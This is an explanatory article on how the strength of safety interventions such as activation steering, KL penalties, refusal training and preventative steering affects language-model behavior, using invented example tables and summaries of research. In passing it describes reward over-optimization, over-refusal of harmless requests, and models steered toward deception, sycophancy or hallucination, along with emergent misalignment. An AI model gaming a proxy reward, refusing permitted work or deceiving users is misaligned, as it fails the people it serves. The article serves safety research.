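# When stronger safety interventions make AI behavior worse

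## Strength, response curves and the ways they can bend

Developers can make a language model behave better by changing its internal signals while it runs, training it further, or writing instructions that it receives before each conversation. Almost all of these methods have a strength setting, usually a number, that controls how hard they push the model. Up to a point, a harder push often produces more of the wanted behavior. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that as the push toward a trait grew, a model showed more of the trait at first and then less. A result like this has more than one possible explanation, and telling them apart takes some background on how these models work and how to read a curve.

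### How a language model works

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a long list of numbers, the activations, and each layer takes in this list and adds to its values. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. The list after the last layer determines the next-token probabilities, so a change to the activations halfway up the stack carries through to the output.

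Training sets the model's weights, which determine what each layer does. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

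Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with instruction fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on requests paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

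A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user. It doesn't change the model's weights. The deployer might use it to supply today's date, forbid a topic, or have the model give every answer in the style of a pirate.

### Settings that can be too strong

Activation steering works on the model while it runs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the usual recipe with code safety. Run the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract the malicious average from the safe one. The difference is a steering vector, v. When a new prompt arrives, add a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

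h ← h + αv

In steering, the coefficient α is the strength. An α of zero changes nothing, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Clamping is closely related to steering. Researchers identify one internal feature associated with a concept and hold it at a fixed value while the model runs, and that value is the strength.

Coefficients from different experiments can't be compared directly, because the effect of a given coefficient α depends on how long the vector is, how large the activations already are and how many layers receive the addition. Bas and Novak tried values from 1 to 20 at a single layer. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the researchers added vectors at every layer, and answers turned to gibberish once α went above 0.4 or below −0.4. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports its best results between 25 and 100.

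Reward training can also go too far. Developers want answers of real quality, the true reward, but a training program can only compute the reward model's score, a proxy reward that approximates it. Lambert describes the typical course of over-optimization: the proxy reward keeps climbing while actual quality peaks and then declines. The common safeguard is a KL penalty, which makes training maximize

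average proxy reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose the starting model Q splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model P splits it 90 to 10. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. The weight β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given divergence.

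Best-of-n selection optimizes the same proxy reward without any training. A program generates n answers to a request and keeps the one with the highest score, so the strength is n.

Refusal training means fine-tuning on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Its strength is the number of such examples, or their share of the training data. The side effect to watch is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Lambert's example is a chat model that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. (Lambert adds that training alone does not account for such failures, since the system prompt and other deployment settings contribute.)

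The wording of instructions also varies in strength. Most readers would agree that "Avoid giving medical advice" is milder than "NEVER give medical advice under ANY circumstances", but there is no unit for measuring how much milder. The horizontal axis of a curve drawn over wordings shows their order but not the distances between them, so the curve's steepness is meaningless.

### Rise, plateau and reversal

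A response curve plots a measured behavior against the strength of an intervention. Pharmacologists call the same plot a dose-response curve. The target behavior is the one the intervention is meant to change, and a side effect is any change in something else, such as accuracy on unrelated questions.

Suppose an intervention is meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers send 100 such requests at each of six strengths of the intervention and count the refusals. Here are three curves they might find.

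| Strength | Steady rise | Plateau | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 60 | 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 | 51 |

On a plateau, extra strength brings no further improvement. In a reversal, the target behavior itself gets worse once strength passes some point, here after 3. The plateau and reversal columns agree up to that strength, so a tester who stopped there could not tell which would follow. A tester who compared only strengths 0 and 5 would see refusals rise from 40 to 51 and mistake the reversal for a modest success, missing the 80 refusals reached at a lower strength.

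### Trade-offs, and how they turn into humps

In a trade-off, the target behavior keeps improving as strength increases, but side effects grow too. Suppose the testers also send 100 harmless requests and count how many the model refuses. One measure of usefulness is the number of dangerous requests refused minus w times the number of harmless requests refused, where w is a weight. The last three columns show this measure for three values of w.

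| Strength | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness, w = 0.25 | Usefulness, w = 1 | Usefulness, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2 | 39.5 | 38 | 34 |
| 1 | 60 | 4 | 59 | 56 | 48 |
| 2 | 75 | 8 | 73 | 67 | **51** |
| 3 | 85 | 16 | 81 | **69** | 37 |
| 4 | 91 | 30 | **83.5** | 61 | 1 |
| 5 | 94 | 52 | 81 | 42 | −62 |

Both measured columns keep rising as strength increases. Usefulness rises and then falls, and its peak (in bold) moves from strength 4 to 3 to 2 as the weight on refusals of harmless requests grows.

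The hump appears because each increase in strength adds fewer good refusals and more bad ones than the last. Going from strength 0 to 1 adds 20 good refusals and 2 bad ones, while going from 4 to 5 adds 3 good and 22 bad. A step is worth taking as long as the number of good refusals it adds exceeds w, the weight on a bad refusal, times the number of bad ones it adds. If B(s) and C(s) are smooth curves for good and bad refusals, an interior peak occurs where B′(s) = wC′(s). When w is above 10, even the first step in the table does more harm than good, so the best strength is zero. When w is below about 0.14, every step is worth taking and the hump disappears.

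Drug researchers face this problem when they choose a dose. Asiimwe, Chtiba and colleagues (2025), in *Postmarketing Assessment of Antibody–Drug Conjugates*, scored doses of two cancer drugs by a weighted sum of benefit (the share of patients who responded) and safety (freedom from treatment-limiting toxicity). They applied weights on benefit from 10 to 90 percent to the same trial data, and moved up a dose only if the score improved by a set minimum. Heavy weights on safety consistently led to the lowest dose. With a minimum improvement of 10 percent and data from all trial phases, only 4 percent of the weightings led to the approved dose of one drug, trastuzumab emtansine, and the median weight on benefit among them was 81 percent.

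Whether a model "got worse above strength 3" can therefore depend on the priorities of the person judging it. A company with a homework helper and a company that screens questions about pathogens could look at the same two sets of measurements, choose different strengths, and both be right.

In a reversal, unlike a trade-off, the best strength stays below the maximum even when side effects are given zero weight. With that weighting, the best strength in the trade-off table becomes 5, the maximum. In the reversal column of the earlier table it stays at 3, because strengths 4 and 5 produce less of the intended benefit. No weighting can justify those two settings unless side effects also shrink past the peak, which would be odd. Reducing the side effects, for example by applying the intervention only to suspicious requests, eases a trade-off and allows a higher strength, but it doesn't fix a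 reversal.

People who don't want to choose an exact weight can set limits instead. The usable range is the strengths at which the target behavior has improved enough and side effects are still acceptable. If the testers want at least 70 dangerous requests refused and will tolerate up to 20 refusals of harmless requests, the usable range in the trade-off table is strengths 2 and 3. If they will tolerate only 5, no strength qualifies. For drug trials, *Dose-Finding Based on Bivariate Efficacy-Toxicity Outcome Using Archimedean Copula* similarly defines a therapeutic range, from the smallest dose with a clinically relevant effect to the largest with acceptable toxicity. Its method searches for a best dose only if that range exists.

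### When the output falls apart

The discussion so far assumes that the counts are meaningful, but a strong enough push can damage the text until they are not. Coherence is how sensible and fluent the text is, and breakdown is when too little coherence remains for scores on the target behavior to be meaningful. In the next invented table, the testers again send 100 dangerous requests at each strength, but this time they sort the answers by hand.

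| Strength | Readable answers | Clear refusals | Dangerous answers | Answers without dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 97 | 73 | 24 | 76 |
| 3 | 80 | 62 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 35 | 27 | 8 | 92 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 99 |

An automatic grader that checks for dangerous content would count gibberish as safe and produce the last column, a near-perfect safety record that is a false success. A grader that checks for clear refusals would produce the third column, which rises to 73 and then falls to 4. This is a false reversal, because the model has lost the ability to write a refusal but gives fewer dangerous answers at every step. In a real reversal, the number of dangerous answers would rise. Among the readable answers alone, the share of refusals plateaus at a little under 80 percent from strength 2 onward, though the figure for strength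 5 is based on five answers.

This happens regularly in steering experiments. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered several models toward chosen concepts at 12 strengths each and plotted the presence of the concept against answer quality. With difference-of-means steering, a small fine-tuned Pythia model (2.8 billion parameters) came close to the concept scores of their own specially trained model only at strengths where the quality of the Pythia model's answers had collapsed. On a chart of concept scores alone, the two methods would have looked nearly equal.

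Some benchmarks address this by including coherence in the score. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), AxBench has a language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for containing the concept, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c). An unreadable answer rated 0 for fluency and 2 for the other two would have an ordinary mean of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of zero, because a single zero rating makes the whole score zero.

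Combining the concept rating with fluency and instruction-following is a sensible safeguard, but the way the score weights them can itself make it rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. In *Retrieval is Enough*, steering at a coefficient of 50 left instruction-following at 1.84 out of 2. From 200 upward, fluency and instruction-following collapsed, and further gains in the concept rating no longer raised the combined score. Picking the best coefficient for each concept gave an average concept rating of 0.78 but a combined score of only 0.20. Someone who saw only the combined score could mistake this for a reversal, but the separate ratings show a trade-off between the concept and the other two qualities, which eventually collapse.

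### Which direction is stronger

Some interventions get weaker as a setting increases, and the KL penalty is the case most likely to mislead. As Lambert explains, a larger penalty coefficient, β, keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the optimizer less freedom to increase reward. Raising β during safety training therefore weakens the training pressure. On a chart with β increasing along the horizontal axis, training is strongest on the left, so damage from over-optimization appears there, where a hasty reader would expect the mildest settings.

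Whether a larger β means a stronger safety intervention depends on what counts as the intervention, even though the formula is the same. Suppose the starting model already refuses dangerous requests, and developers now train it to earn reward on mathematics. The penalty can then act as the safeguard, because it keeps the model close to the version that refuses, and a larger β gives more protection. Negative steering coefficients can cause a similar but smaller confusion, because −2 is a lower number than −1 but a stronger push.

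## Steering vectors for character traits

Bas and Novak reported the rise and fall after testing 50 behaviors in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They posted the paper in November 2025 and retitled it *What Can We Actually Steer?* in a January 2026 revision, whose abstract gives the same findings. The behaviors fall into five categories: persona archetypes (a pirate, a vegan advocate), personality traits (extraversion, neuroticism), misalignment behaviors (deception, sycophancy, hallucination), formatting cues (capital letters, double spacing) and public figures (Marie Curie, Alan Turing). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, and hallucination means stating invented things as fact.

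Bas and Novak tried only positive coefficients, which steer the model toward a behavior, even a bad one. Steering toward deception therefore counted as a success when the model became more deceptive. A safety team would normally subtract such a vector, and Bas and Novak's curves don't show whether the effect of subtraction also peaks.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

To build a steering vector for sycophancy, for example, the researchers prepared five prompts meant to bring out the behavior and five meant to bring out its opposite or something neutral. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, giving 200 examples per behavior. (The paper gives a total of 2,000 for all behaviors, but 50 behaviors at 200 each would make 10,000.) They ran the examples through the model and recorded the activations at layer 15, roughly halfway through. As in the code-safety example, the steering vector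 is the average activation for the positive examples minus the average for the negative ones.

If the same questions are used with both sets of prompts, the subtraction cancels most of what the questions contribute, such as their subject matter. The differences between the two sets of prompts remain. These should include sycophancy, but they also include accidental differences in wording. If the five positive prompts were more emphatic than the five negative ones, the vector would also represent some emphasis.

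The researchers then steered the model's answers at the same layer, with coefficients from 1 to 20.

A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then graded each answer in three separate calls: for trait expression, using a rubric specific to the trait, for coherence, and for relevance to the question. The judge had to reply with a single token on a scale from 0 to 100. A program read the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and averaged the possible grades, weighted by probability, so a 0.6 probability of 80 and a 0.4 probability of 70 would give a score of 76. The program treated refusals as missing, along with any item where numbers received less than a quarter of the probability. This can distort a comparison, because if a fifth of the answers drop out at one coefficient and none at another, the two averages cover different sets of answers.

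### Where the peaks are

Trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. For most personas, trait expression fell overall as the coefficient increased from 1 to 20, as expected if the peak is near the low end.

A minority of behaviors, mostly related to formatting, kept improving as steering got stronger. Bas and Novak don't explain why. One possibility is that incoherent text can still show double spacing but not a personality.

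The paper ranks the peaks by category but doesn't give their values. Persona archetypes and formatting cues reached the highest peaks, at modest coefficients. Personality traits and misalignment behaviors peaked lower and declined earlier, and public figures did worst. The paper also reports average trait scores and compares them with the same model's scores when it was simply told to play the part.

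| Category | Peak as the coefficient varies | Average score, steered | Average score, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona archetypes | among the highest | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits | lower, with an earlier decline | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | lower, with an earlier decline | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures | worst overall | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The rankings by peak and by average are hard to reconcile. Personality traits have one of the lower peaks but the highest average, while archetypes have a higher peak but a lower average. If both columns covered the same coefficients, a curve that peaks lower and declines earlier would usually have the lower average. The averages therefore probably come from a different selection of runs, and it would be a mistake to read 90.8 as the height of a peak.

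The title of the first version, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, is based on average scores. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply the biographical knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. Averaged over all trials, however, steered answers were less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. They scored 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88.

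### Reversal or breakdown?

It's hard to say whether the falling half of the curve is a real reversal or a breakdown in the model's answers. Where coherence is close to zero, the answers are mostly fragments, and a judge grading them for extraversion will probably give a low score. But the decline could also begin earlier, while the answers are still readable, which would make it a real reversal. Bas and Novak plotted average trait expression and average coherence separately, and their plots fit both explanations. Trait scores for the coherent answers alone would show which is right.

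Anyone who only needs a working coefficient can avoid the question by searching for one. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search that is limited to settings with an average coherence of at least 75 and picks the one where the trait is strongest.

The rest of the design also limits what the peaks can show. Bas and Novak steered one model at one layer, and they point out that formatting and personality may be easiest to change at different depths. A behavior that looks unsteerable at layer 15 might respond well at layer 10. They relied on one judge, which may give higher marks to a caricature than to a subtle performance. They also report no comparison with random vectors of the kind in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which tested each sycophancy vector against ten random ones at the same coefficient. The rise and fall is a credible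 description of what happened in this setup, but the position of the peak shouldn't be carried over to another model. (A later section covers the theory of why even the probability of a single token can peak.)

### Predicting the peak from the vector

Sweeping 20 coefficients for every behavior takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which vectors will work. Bas and Novak tested whether the separation between the positive and negative examples predicts this. Across the 50 behaviors, its correlation with average trait expression under steering was −0.045 (p = 0.756), so separation explained about 0.2 percent of the variation. However, they describe separation inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the examples' trait scores.

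In a master's thesis, Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that separation does predict success. Braun projected the positive and negative activations onto the steering direction and divided the distance between their means by their typical spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2)

Two clusters 10 units apart have a d′ of 5 if each has a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 20. In tests of an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, steering worked better on sets with a higher d′ and on sets where the differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

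These results do not contradict each other. The distance between two clusters is a poor guide on its own to whether they overlap, and Braun measured shifts between two fixed answers, whereas Bas and Novak graded free text. In practice, it is still worth looking at the spread of the examples as well as the gap between their averages.

The number of examples mattered more. Bas and Novak varied it while testing coefficients from 1 to 10. With few examples, trait expression peaked at a low coefficient, but with more examples it kept growing as the coefficient rose, and quality collapsed at a higher coefficient. Their chart of this effect covers only the vegan persona. They also noticed that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as they added data.

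Ordinary sampling noise could account for both observations. Suppose each pair of examples gives the true trait direction μ plus independent noise with total variance σ². The average over n pairs then has an expected squared length of

‖μ‖² + σ²/n

Suppose ‖μ‖ is 3 and σ² is 160. With 10 pairs, the squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, so the vector is about 5 units long, with 3 units of trait and 4 units of noise roughly at right angles. With 100 pairs, the trait part is still 3, but the noise shrinks to about 1.3. A larger coefficient multiplies both parts, so the vector built from 10 pairs disturbs the model much more for the same push toward the trait and has a smaller range of usable coefficients.

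### Behaviors that steer backwards

On some inputs, a steering vector makes the intended behavior less likely even at low strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had one answer that showed the behavior and one that didn't. For each question, the researchers compared the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, at seven multipliers of the vector from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means that raising the multiplier makes the answer showing the behavior less likely, which they called anti-steerability. In several sets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

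Braun later found the same thing for about a third of test questions, though the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across sets. Seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, performed about equally well.

Some of this variation has a superficial cause. For some behaviors, Tan and colleagues found that the vector worked better when the desired answer was labeled A rather than B, or Yes rather than No, even though they had balanced the labels in the data used to build the vector. These label effects left much of the variation unexplained.

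Incoherent text can't explain the harm here, because the model writes no text and the score depends only on two tokens. Excessive strength doesn't explain it either, since the score on an anti-steerable question gets worse even with a small multiplier. The average can hide this harm. If steering adds 2 points on each of 60 questions and removes 1 point on each of 40, the average gain is 0.8. Doubling the multiplier would roughly double both the average gain and the harm to the 40, but a developer looking at the average curve would see steady improvement.

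### Summaries that become false

Multiple-choice tests leave out most of what people use language models for. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarized chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. They built vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, and applied them at strengths from −5 to 5.

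The effect of steering strength differed by property. In Llama 8B, sentiment became steadily more positive up to a strength of 5. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 but were lower at 5, where the text had degraded, so the drop is better described as breakdown than as a reversal. Toxicity barely changed until the strength reached 2, probably because of the model's safety training, and by then the text was degrading. One toxic summary at strength 5 was a single swear word repeated. At −5, where the vector pushed away from toxicity, the model summarized the same article as a string of "and and and". A toxicity detector might well classify that summary as non-toxic, but the unsteered summary wasn't toxic either.

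Across the models, quality dropped substantially once the steering strength went beyond 2 in either direction. Braun and colleagues report that the model first invents facts that suit the steering direction, then repeats itself at higher strengths. In one example, a small Llama model summarized a story about social media criticism of the airline Finnair over whether it flew through Ukrainian airspace. With positive steering at 1.5, the model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

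The researchers also checked 25 news summaries per setting by hand and counted contradictions of the source.

| Property steered | Model | No steering | Steered at −1.5 | Steered at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Readability | Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Readability | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are small samples, and a difference between 1 and 4 could be luck. But sentiment steering raised the count in all four comparisons, at a strength that the automatic checks would have passed. For Llama 8B, scores for similarity to a reference summary were stable under sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5, so a team that set its limit by those scores would have judged 1.5 safe. Coherence ratings can also miss the side effect of false statements, since an invented compliment to an airline is still fluent.

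Pairing a steering vector with a matching instruction in the prompt allowed the vector to be applied at a lower strength. In Gemma 12B, steering plus prompting at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment as much as steering alone at about 1.5. Another variant did not add the vector at tokens where the activations were already further toward the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control.

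### Steering during training

All the methods so far apply the vector while the model answers users. Preventative steering applies it during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Fine-tuning on flawed data, such as wrong medical answers, can give a model a bad trait that shows up far outside medicine, and they wanted to prevent this.

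The method adds the vector for the *bad* trait during training. Suppose fitting the flawed data requires moving the activations 3 units toward the trait. Without steering, training changes the weights until they produce all 3 units. If developers add 2 units during training, the weights need to produce only 1, which is all that remains once the developers remove the vector. If they add 4, the weights learn to push 1 unit back, and the finished model shows less of the trait than the original did. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the effect goes in the same direction.

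It also explains why the more intuitive approach, steering away from the trait during training, can backfire. The weights then have to produce the 3 units plus enough to cancel the steering. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from the bad direction raised misaligned behavior from 24 to 51 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model.

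*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, by two of the originators, Chen and Arditi (2025), shows the downside of larger coefficients. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on those facts from about 6 to 93 percent but also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering at a coefficient of 1.25, applied at all layers, returned hallucination to its original level, with 79 percent accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector while the model answered questions required a coefficient of 2.0 to return hallucination to that level, and accuracy fell to 37 percent.

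Chen and Arditi call the loss from preventative steering minor. It is the smaller of the two losses, but 14 points is about a sixth of what the model had learned. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam often used to check for damage, did not fall, so testing with that exam alone would not have revealed the loss. The loss probably occurred because a new fact and an invented one look alike to a model that has encountered neither, as Chen and Arditi note. The vector supplied some of the model's tendency to state unfamiliar things, and that part disappeared when the vector was removed.

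They also trained with steering on data without the bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination scores dropped from their normal levels to about zero, as the arithmetic above suggests, and MMLU scores barely changed.

Other groups have had good results at the strengths they tried. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that persona-vector steering removed about 95 percent of the broad misbehavior that follows narrow fine-tuning, without hurting performance on harmless training tasks. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compared coefficients of 1 and 5 at a single layer and kept 5 because it worked better. With only those two values tested, the best coefficient could be between them or above 5.

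Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed sweep in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that induce sycophancy or hallucination while steering at one layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Steering only partly suppressed the traits. Trait expression was 89 to 100 percent after fine-tuning without steering, and hallucination was still at least 70 percent in every model at a coefficient of 3. In the follow-up by Chen and Arditi, a coefficient of 1.25 had been enough, but they steered every layer and used different data.

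Compliance with harmful requests changed far more than hallucination did. Training on the hallucination data had made the models much less likely to refuse, and steering restored many of the refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 61.0 percent without steering to 14.5 percent at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose to 22.0 percent at 3. Coherence stayed flat and MMLU scores hardly changed, so broken text doesn't explain the rise. It might be due to chance, because Tang and colleagues trained only one model at each setting. The two Qwen models ended at 4.4 and 6.3 percent.

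The sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy most in Llama, to 27.9 percent. But Llama's HarmBench figure rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while its compliance with unsafe prompts on another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent. A developer who tracked sycophancy, coherence and MMLU would have seen only good results. One who added a single safety test could have concluded that steering made the model slightly safer or slightly more dangerous, depending on the test.

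## A mathematical account of steering strength

Bas and Novak found the peak in trait expression by testing a series of coefficients. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead derived mathematically how a simplified language model's output must change as the steering coefficient α grows. In their theory, the probability of most individual tokens peaks, but the total probability of the concept never falls. The theory therefore does not easily explain why Bas and Novak's trait score rises and then drops.

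### The simplified model

The intervention is the usual h ← h + αv, where v is again the average activation for positive prompts minus the average for negative ones. Instead of layers, the model has a separate list of numbers h for each prompt, which training can set freely, and a single matrix W that turns h into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities.

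In this model, a concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary of nine letters, with three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek. Each prompt contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has two possible probabilities, a higher one after prompts from its own concept and a lower one after all other prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the trained model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. They acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words.

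Under these assumptions, steering changes the logit of each token z in a straight line. The slope of the line is

M(z) = average of log p(z | prompt) over the positive prompts − the same average over the negative prompts

Tokens in the target concept have positive slopes. All the others, the off-target tokens, have slopes of zero or less. If p(z) is a token's probability before steering, its probability afterwards is

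p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

with the sum taken over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose that after an uppercase prompt, the uppercase letters have a total probability of 0.90, and the lowercase and Greek letters have totals of 0.05 each. The steering vector is the average for lowercase prompts minus the average for uppercase prompts. At α = 1, the uppercase part cancels, and the model makes the same predictions as it would after a lowercase prompt: 0.90 lowercase, 0.05 uppercase, and 0.05 Greek. At α = 2, the lowercase total rises to 0.997, which is higher than any actual prompt could produce.

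### Why single tokens peak

In another invented example, the target concept has two tokens, with starting probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 and slopes of 2 and 3. The other tokens have a combined starting probability of 0.85 and a slope of 0.

| α | First target token | Second target token | All other tokens | Target total | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.35 |
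| 1 | 0.285 | 0.387 | 0.328 | 0.672 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.206 | 0.762 | 0.032 | 0.968 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.908 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 2.90 |

The first target token's probability nearly triples and then falls below its starting value, even though steering raises the token's logit at every step. The second token's logit rises faster, and since probabilities must add up to 1, the second token's growing probability eventually reduces the first's.

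The last column explains the timing. It is the average of the slopes, weighted by the current probabilities, and a token's probability changes at the rate

current probability × (M(z) − average slope)

A token therefore gains probability as long as its slope is above the average. Steering moves probability toward tokens with steeper slopes, which raises the average at a rate equal to the variance of the slopes. Because a variance can't be negative, the average never falls back below a token's slope after passing it, so the token's probability peaks once and doesn't rise again. In the table, the average reaches the first token's slope of 2 at α ≈ 1.18, where that token's probability peaks at 0.29.

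There are two exceptions. Tokens with the highest slope in the vocabulary keep rising, and tokens with the lowest keep falling.

Off-target tokens peak earlier than target tokens because their slopes are lower, so the average slope reaches theirs first. In the letters example, the Greek letters have a slope of 0. Their total probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.105 at α = 0.5 and returns to 0.05 at α = 1, while the probability of lowercase letters rises throughout. A weak push from uppercase to lowercase would therefore also roughly double the probability of Greek letters.

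The α at which a token peaks also depends on the prompt. If the second target token had started at 0.005 and the other tokens at 0.895, the first token would have peaked at α ≈ 1.96 instead of 1.18. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to adapt α to the prompt.

### The concept as a whole

Adding up the target tokens gives a simpler curve. Let F(α) be their total probability. Then

F(α) = ½ [1 + tanh((r + ν(α)) / 2)]

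Here r is the log-odds of the concept before steering, log(F/(1 − F)) at α = 0, and ν(α) is the amount that steering at strength α adds to it. As α increases, ν(α) grows at a rate equal to the average slope of the target tokens minus the average slope of all other tokens. Target tokens have positive slopes and the others don't, so ν(α) always increases with α.

In the worked example, the log-odds of the target total are −1.73, 0.72, 3.41 and 6.26 at the four strengths. They rise almost linearly with strength, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle.

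Competing concepts can rise for a while, but one that contains neither the steepest nor the least steep tokens eventually disappears. (The paper's prose describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives a final probability of zero.)

Experiments had already shown the S-shape. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 and Mistral models toward concepts such as humor and truthfulness and used a tanh curve to describe how often classifiers found the concept in the answers. They justified the curve informally, arguing that the effect is proportional to α until the concept is always present or always absent, after which it can't grow any further.

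### The cost in prediction quality

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. For small α, steering raises it by about

½ × variance of the slopes × α²

The variance weights tokens by their unsteered probabilities, and the full theorem averages it over prompts. There is no term proportional to α, because perfect training has put the model at the minimum of its cross-entropy. A small amount of steering in any direction therefore raises the cross-entropy very little, and the increase grows with the square of α.

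The variance of the slopes in the worked example is 0.73, so the formula gives an increase of 0.0036 at α = 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.0039. Doubling α to 0.2 raises the exact value to 0.0164, about four times as much. The approximation is poor by α = 3, where it gives 3.3 and the exact value is 5.1. Von Rütte and colleagues also modeled the loss of fluency as growing with α², but the theorem supports this only for α near zero.

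Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. This is true when performance is measured by cross-entropy on training text, which worsens with any change in the model's behavior, including the change the developer wanted. For example, a model steered away from insults will be worse at predicting the insulting comments in its training data.

### How the prompt drops out

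In the simplified model, an enormous α leaves only the steepest tokens. Real transformers end up somewhere else, because they contain normalization layers. These rescale a list of activations to a standard length before the next computation uses it. One common version is

LN(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in the list and ‖h‖ is its length. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

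Take two prompts whose activations are just (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and a steering vector (1, 0). Dividing by the length, and ignoring √d and the weights, gives these directions:

| α | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| 10 | (0.96, 0.29) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 100 | (1.00, 0.04) | (1.00, 0.03) |

The two prompts' activations start at right angles to each other and become almost indistinguishable after steering. Steering leaves the original activations in place but adds a vector so large that dividing by the total length shrinks the original activations to nearly nothing.

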